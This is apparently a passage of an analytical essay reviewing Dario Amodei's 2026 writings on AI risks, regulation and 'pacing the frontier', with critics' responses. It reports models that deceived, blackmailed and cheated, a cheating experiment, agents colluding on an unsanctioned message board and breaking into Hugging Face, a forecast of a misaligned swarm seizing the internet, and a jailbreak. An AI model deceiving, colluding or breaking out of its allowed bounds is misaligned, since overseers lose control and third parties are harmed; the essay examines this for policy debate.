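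According to the January essay, access matters because people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to kill at random. They are probably highly educated, with stable lives and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will supply that skill by guiding an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair.

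He reports that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He doesn't give the starting likelihood, so the resulting chance could still be small. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its successors under stricter protections, which its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3. It also added classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. On some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users, and Amodei worries that competitors will omit them to save money.

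Amodei's 2023 forecast was nearly right about timing, and he has since made it more specific. In January 2026, halfway through the forecast window, he wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. In June, a month before the window closed, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that had already appeared. By his own account, the full danger was still slightly ahead, so the date has slipped by at least some months. The January version also specifies who would gain the ability and adds the condition "without safeguards". That condition makes the claim harder for outsiders to check, because the public only uses Claude with the safeguards on.

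The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack doesn't count against Amodei's 2023 forecast, which was about what AI would make possible. In 2026 he bets that attacks won't start as soon as they become widely possible. He thinks the best objection to his concern is that people who could carry out such an attack may not do so. Biological weapons may not appeal to violent people, because they can infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't fit military fantasies. Most disturbed individuals may also be unable to manage the months of patient work required.

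Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Terrorists with a cause, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have shown great patience, and the motive has to appear only once. He sees a serious risk that, among millions of people over a few years, someone will carry out an attack with casualties in the millions. His reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the size of the risk depends on how rare the motive is, and he has no estimate of that.

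### Cyberattacks arrived first

Amodei mentioned cyberattacks only briefly in January, although he noted that AI-led attacks had already happened on a large scale, some of them for state espionage. He ranked them below biological threats because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because an infection spreads by itself, while detection, treatment and vaccination all take organisation.

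By June he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and its risks in general had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities he said had "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world. He expected biological risks next and serious autonomy risks perhaps soon after.

This order of arrival doesn't reverse the January ranking, which was by severity. The most severe threat can easily come last, because severity depends on how much harm a threat could do and how hard it is to stop, while timing depends on how soon AI becomes good enough and whether anyone is ready to use it. Criminals and spies were already attacking computers every day, so better tools had immediate users, while very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic. The events of 2026 don't show that Amodei ranked the two threats correctly either, because there has been no AI-assisted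 biological attack to compare with the cyberattacks.

Amodei ranks biology first only among the ways individuals and small groups could cause destruction. He writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about large, established actors using AI to seize power.

### Who might seize power

In 2024 Amodei was already worried about autocrats using AI. The 2026 essay explains what AI would change for them. A dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and most of them will be cruel only up to a point. Armed drones would have no such limit. An AI could also read the world's electronic communications to list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a personal AI agent could shape its user's opinions over years.

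Amodei now lists four kinds of actor, in order of severity:

- The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
- Democracies that are competitive in AI. They have legitimate military uses for it, but the tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people.
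- Other non-democratic countries with large datacenters, which could seize the buildings and run AI developed elsewhere.
- AI companies, which control the models and datacenters and could manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users.

Amodei sharpened his 2024 warning by widening its scope. He calls the entry on companies awkward for someone in his job to write, and it goes well beyond the 2024 essay's remark that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally. In June 2026 he added speed and secrecy to the warning, describing "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". He has not given a date or a probability for any of these risks.

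Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but this increases one of the dangers he lists. He compares democracies to an immune system, which can turn on the body. He proposes that they use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule clearly excludes mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but it is much less clear about autonomous weapons. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army with nobody in a position to refuse.

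Critics objected to China's place at the top of the list. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Amodei treats China as an existential threat when it is another country of human beings with the same basic desires and fears. Amodei anticipates part of this, writing that he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI. His argument is about a form of government, so the shared humanity of its citizens doesn't answer it. Mowshowitz's objection was more practical. Like Amodei, he supports restricting chip exports to China, but he doubts that such an adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

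### Can Anthropic train Claude to be good?

Amodei's first defence against loss of control is better training. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that sets out values and the reasons for them, rather than on a list of forbidden requests, in the hope that a model with a good character will behave well in situations a list wouldn't cover. In January Amodei called it "a feasible goal for 2026" to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of this document. Fortune reported this as Anthropic's goal for the end of the year, which is a fair reading, since he predicted only that it was within reach. He didn't specify how rare "almost never" is or who decides what the spirit of the constitution requires, so Anthropic could miss the goal and outsiders would be unable to prove it.

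His optimism rested on Anthropic's recent experience. He wrote that training at the level of character and identity "is surprisingly powerful and generalizes well", meaning its effects carry over to situations unlike those in training. He added that nobody could be sure of this.

The cheating experiment gives him some support. Once the instructions invited Claude to cheat, it could cheat and still regard itself as good, and the other destructive behaviour no longer followed. Changing how the model saw itself thus affected much more than cheating, which is also a danger, since a bad self-image had spread to other behaviour too. Amodei mentions a hypothesis that would explain both results. A model first learns to simulate characters, for instance by predicting what someone in a novel will say, and Claude may still work by acting as one coherent character, which the constitution would describe.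 In January Anthropic's researchers were still working on ways to test this.

One experiment is weak evidence for a general claim, especially as the researchers already knew which behaviour to fix. Amodei accepts that new situations could expose previously unseen faults in a more capable Claude's constitutional training.

He therefore wants a second, independent defence in interpretability, the practice of looking inside a model. He compares it to opening a watch that still keeps time to check for a part that is about to fail. In principle, it could reveal what a model would do in situations nobody can test. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, compared it to an MRI scan in remarks that Windows Central quoted in September 2025, and said the company could retrain a model whose motivations looked dangerous.

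In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In January 2026 he reported that researchers had made progress towards this goal and could identify tens of millions of concepts inside Claude, trace some of the steps by which it reaches an answer, and use these methods to look for deception before a release. He did not repeat the date or say whether Anthropic was on course to meet it.

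## Revision or continuity, and the later call to slow down

Readers of the January essay disagreed about how much Amodei's views had changed. Mowshowitz called it "entirely consistent" with his earlier work, while the University of Illinois Chicago's law library saw a shift from optimism to sober warning. Kahn found old concerns in starker language, sometimes with shorter timelines, and thought the remedies were newer than the warnings.

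Mowshowitz's account of the dangers is closest to the record. Amodei had warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, and later that year he publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe. Kahn noticed that some timelines had shortened, but the earliest date for powerful AI had moved about a year later. The remedies that affect the speed of AI weren't new in January either. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 and had already campaigned for controls on chip exports.

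Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is consistent but wrong. Kahn said the warnings help Anthropic's brand, which could be true whether or not they are sound. Greenblatt objected that the essay implies Anthropic has the safety problem under control.

Greenblatt has a point, although Amodei describes Claude's failures at length and never claims to have solved the problem. He writes that he is optimistic about a mixture of better training, interpretability, disclosure and legislation. He worries most about the legislation and about "the least responsible players", so a reader could easily conclude that the danger comes from other companies.

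Amodei's claim that nobody can substantially slow AI also matters to Anthropic's reason for existing. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, quotes the company calling its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. The bet looks worse if people could agree to delay powerful AI.

### The January case against slowing down

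In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or "even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". His argument runs as follows:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all companies in democratic countries slow down, authoritarian countries will keep going.
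4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because AI is worth too much to them and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

The third and fourth steps matter most, because a government can solve the problem in the second step by binding all its companies at once. Amodei accepted this and wanted a common legal framework to manage the race between companies in democracies.

Amodei allowed for "a slight moderation" of the pace. He argued that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment would hold them back for a few years, and that democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead.

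He wanted regulation to begin with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He feared that stricter rules would turn into "safety theater" and provoke a backlash. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy how easy it is to draw a line that looks sensible but turns out to be silly. But he saw a decent chance that much more significant action would become necessary if there were stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about it to write useful rules.

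### Binding rules in June

By June, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". He said transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to submit their most advanced models to technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

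This followed the condition he had set in January. It also left the argument against slowing mostly intact, because a rule about releases doesn't stop a company from training a model and using it internally to build the next one.

Days later, the US government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for about three weeks (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). The government acted on a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Outside experts said the jailbreak applied to every leading model. If they were right, the episode is an example of the badly aimed intervention Amodei had warned about in January.

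Anthropic had also begun to talk about slowing down. Scientific American reported that the company called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic didn't propose to pause alone, saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this statement second-hand. By August the idea was called "pacing". According to *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in that debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

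### "We must slow the pace"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that progress would still seem fast.

One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

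The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

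That forecast is for some time between March and September 2027. It assumes that capabilities will grow while misalignment stays about the same, which slowing down is meant to prevent. Amodei also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every leading developer to act as if this one had happened to it. This partly answers Greenblatt's objection.

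His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each leading company, including its training processes, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

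According to Parekh, Amodei preferred a series of capability "checkpoints" for the second step. If a model could break out of common sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run untrusted software, it would need certified alignment properties before release. He thought companies could game limits on computing power or on the internal use of AI for AI research more easily than checkpoints.

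For the third step he ranked four possible agreements with Beijing:

- A ban on using AI for biological weapons, which he considered feasible.
- Testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the arms control treaties of the Cold War and "just on the edge of possible" in Parekh's summary.
- A full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

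### His answer to his own argument

The September plan addresses the January point about competitors fairly directly. Regulation would cover every leading American developer, so none would fall behind by being careful, and the embedded evaluators would make cheating harder.

Amodei had treated China as a reason not to slow down, but he later treated it as a limit on how much to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wanted to make that lead as large as possible through export controls, action against smuggling and better protection against model theft. His January essay had also presented the lead as a buffer, but he now put much more emphasis on using it to slow down.

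Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Under the rule, without an agreement with China, developers have that time only if the American lead is at least a year or two, or if export controls can extend it that far.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to giving up any of the lead. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) made this criticism in more detail, arguing that China can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and steal models, and that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Amodei had written that an international agreement would need to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. President Trump also rejected the proposal that weekend, saying that "whoever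 wins AI wins" and that people were bringing up things that wouldn't happen.

The opposite problem is that China has little reason to accept such a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing will not agree to stay permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Bauschard feared that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time, and prompt it to act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei, because the large lead he needs to slow down safely could make China less willing to cooperate, and he needs its cooperation to slow down for long.

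Bauschard also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obediently serve the Chinese state. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that the Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks and that, even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

The race that Amodei described in January looks similar from China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. Liu wrote that if he held up the work, other companies' models would still develop and end his career. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An agreement to slow down would need the trust of researchers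 like Liu, and a plan to keep American companies as far ahead as possible is unlikely to win it.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei quantified the idea on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. By "full" he meant a loop that runs without human intervention or understanding.

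The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. This limits the internal use of AI for AI research. In September, he had considered that kind of rule, among others, easier to game.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Parekh's later post, *AI* (2026), adds that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

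In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered the offer far too small. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he needs to stop. He now thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He wrote that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days, less than three months.

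By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. Both totals are upper limits because they assume no progress during the waits, when researchers could continue working with the previous model. Häggström's criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's voluntary step than against the legislation.

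He also argued that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. His view is one side of a wider dispute over whether companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. Anthropic's remark about changing the front-runner is the standard reply. In Part 2 Amodei added that building AI safely is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise is in tension with the second step of his January argument, that if one company stopped, others would build AI nearly as fast.

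Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He called even the best practices that Anthropic is trying to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate". But he agreed with two important details of the proposal. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply with the new rules.

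### Whose interests the warnings serve

The September essay won quick support from Amodei's competitors. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

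Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that Anthropic uses warnings of existential risk as marketing, and that the September essay continued a pattern going back to the company's founding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Amodei was sincere but found that all his proposals benefited Anthropic. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

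Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November, and Parekh notes that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Part 2. Investors therefore apparently didn't expect the 14-day wait or the training delay to cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Häggström's complaint that the sacrifice was small.

Karpf objected to the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf argued that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, whereas evaluators invited by a company may be underpaid and hope for a job there. He thought the arrangement was closer to the one between Enron and its compliant auditor, Arthur Andersen.

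In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic reported giving six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms address censorship, but the evaluators still depend on Anthropic's consent, as Karpf feared. Amodei's proposal to require such access by law would answer that part of the criticism if Congress passed it.

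Amodei knew about these suspicions. He wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and in November that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Neither statement establishes the motive for the warnings, but whether the botnet forecast is correct doesn't depend on who gains from it.

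### Which claims he revised

Amodei's move from transparency to binding rules continued his earlier position. In January he said what would justify stronger regulation, and in June he called for it on those grounds. He still rejects a full pause and insists that democracies stay ahead of China.

In January, Amodei argued that AI development couldn't be slowed, and he blamed the failure of even mild measures on the money to be made from AI. A swarm of agents breaking into a website doesn't by itself make slowing down easier, but it could help indirectly by frightening people into cooperating. In September, three of his main competitors took less than a day to back his call to slow down. By November he could also point to a White House accord that advocated steps like embedded evaluators, and to an incident hotline with China. These are signs that the politics had changed, although the hotline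 isn't an enforceable limit on AI development.

Amodei's explanation fits his position in 2023 better than his position in January 2026. In September he wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But when he called substantial slowing untenable in January 2026, he was already describing models that deceived, blackmailed and cheated, so researchers had plenty to study.

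The amount of slowing also changed. In January he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, so an extra year or two would double the wait, which is hard to call a "slight moderation". In November he still called "stopping or pausing" AI infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer said the same of substantially slowing it.
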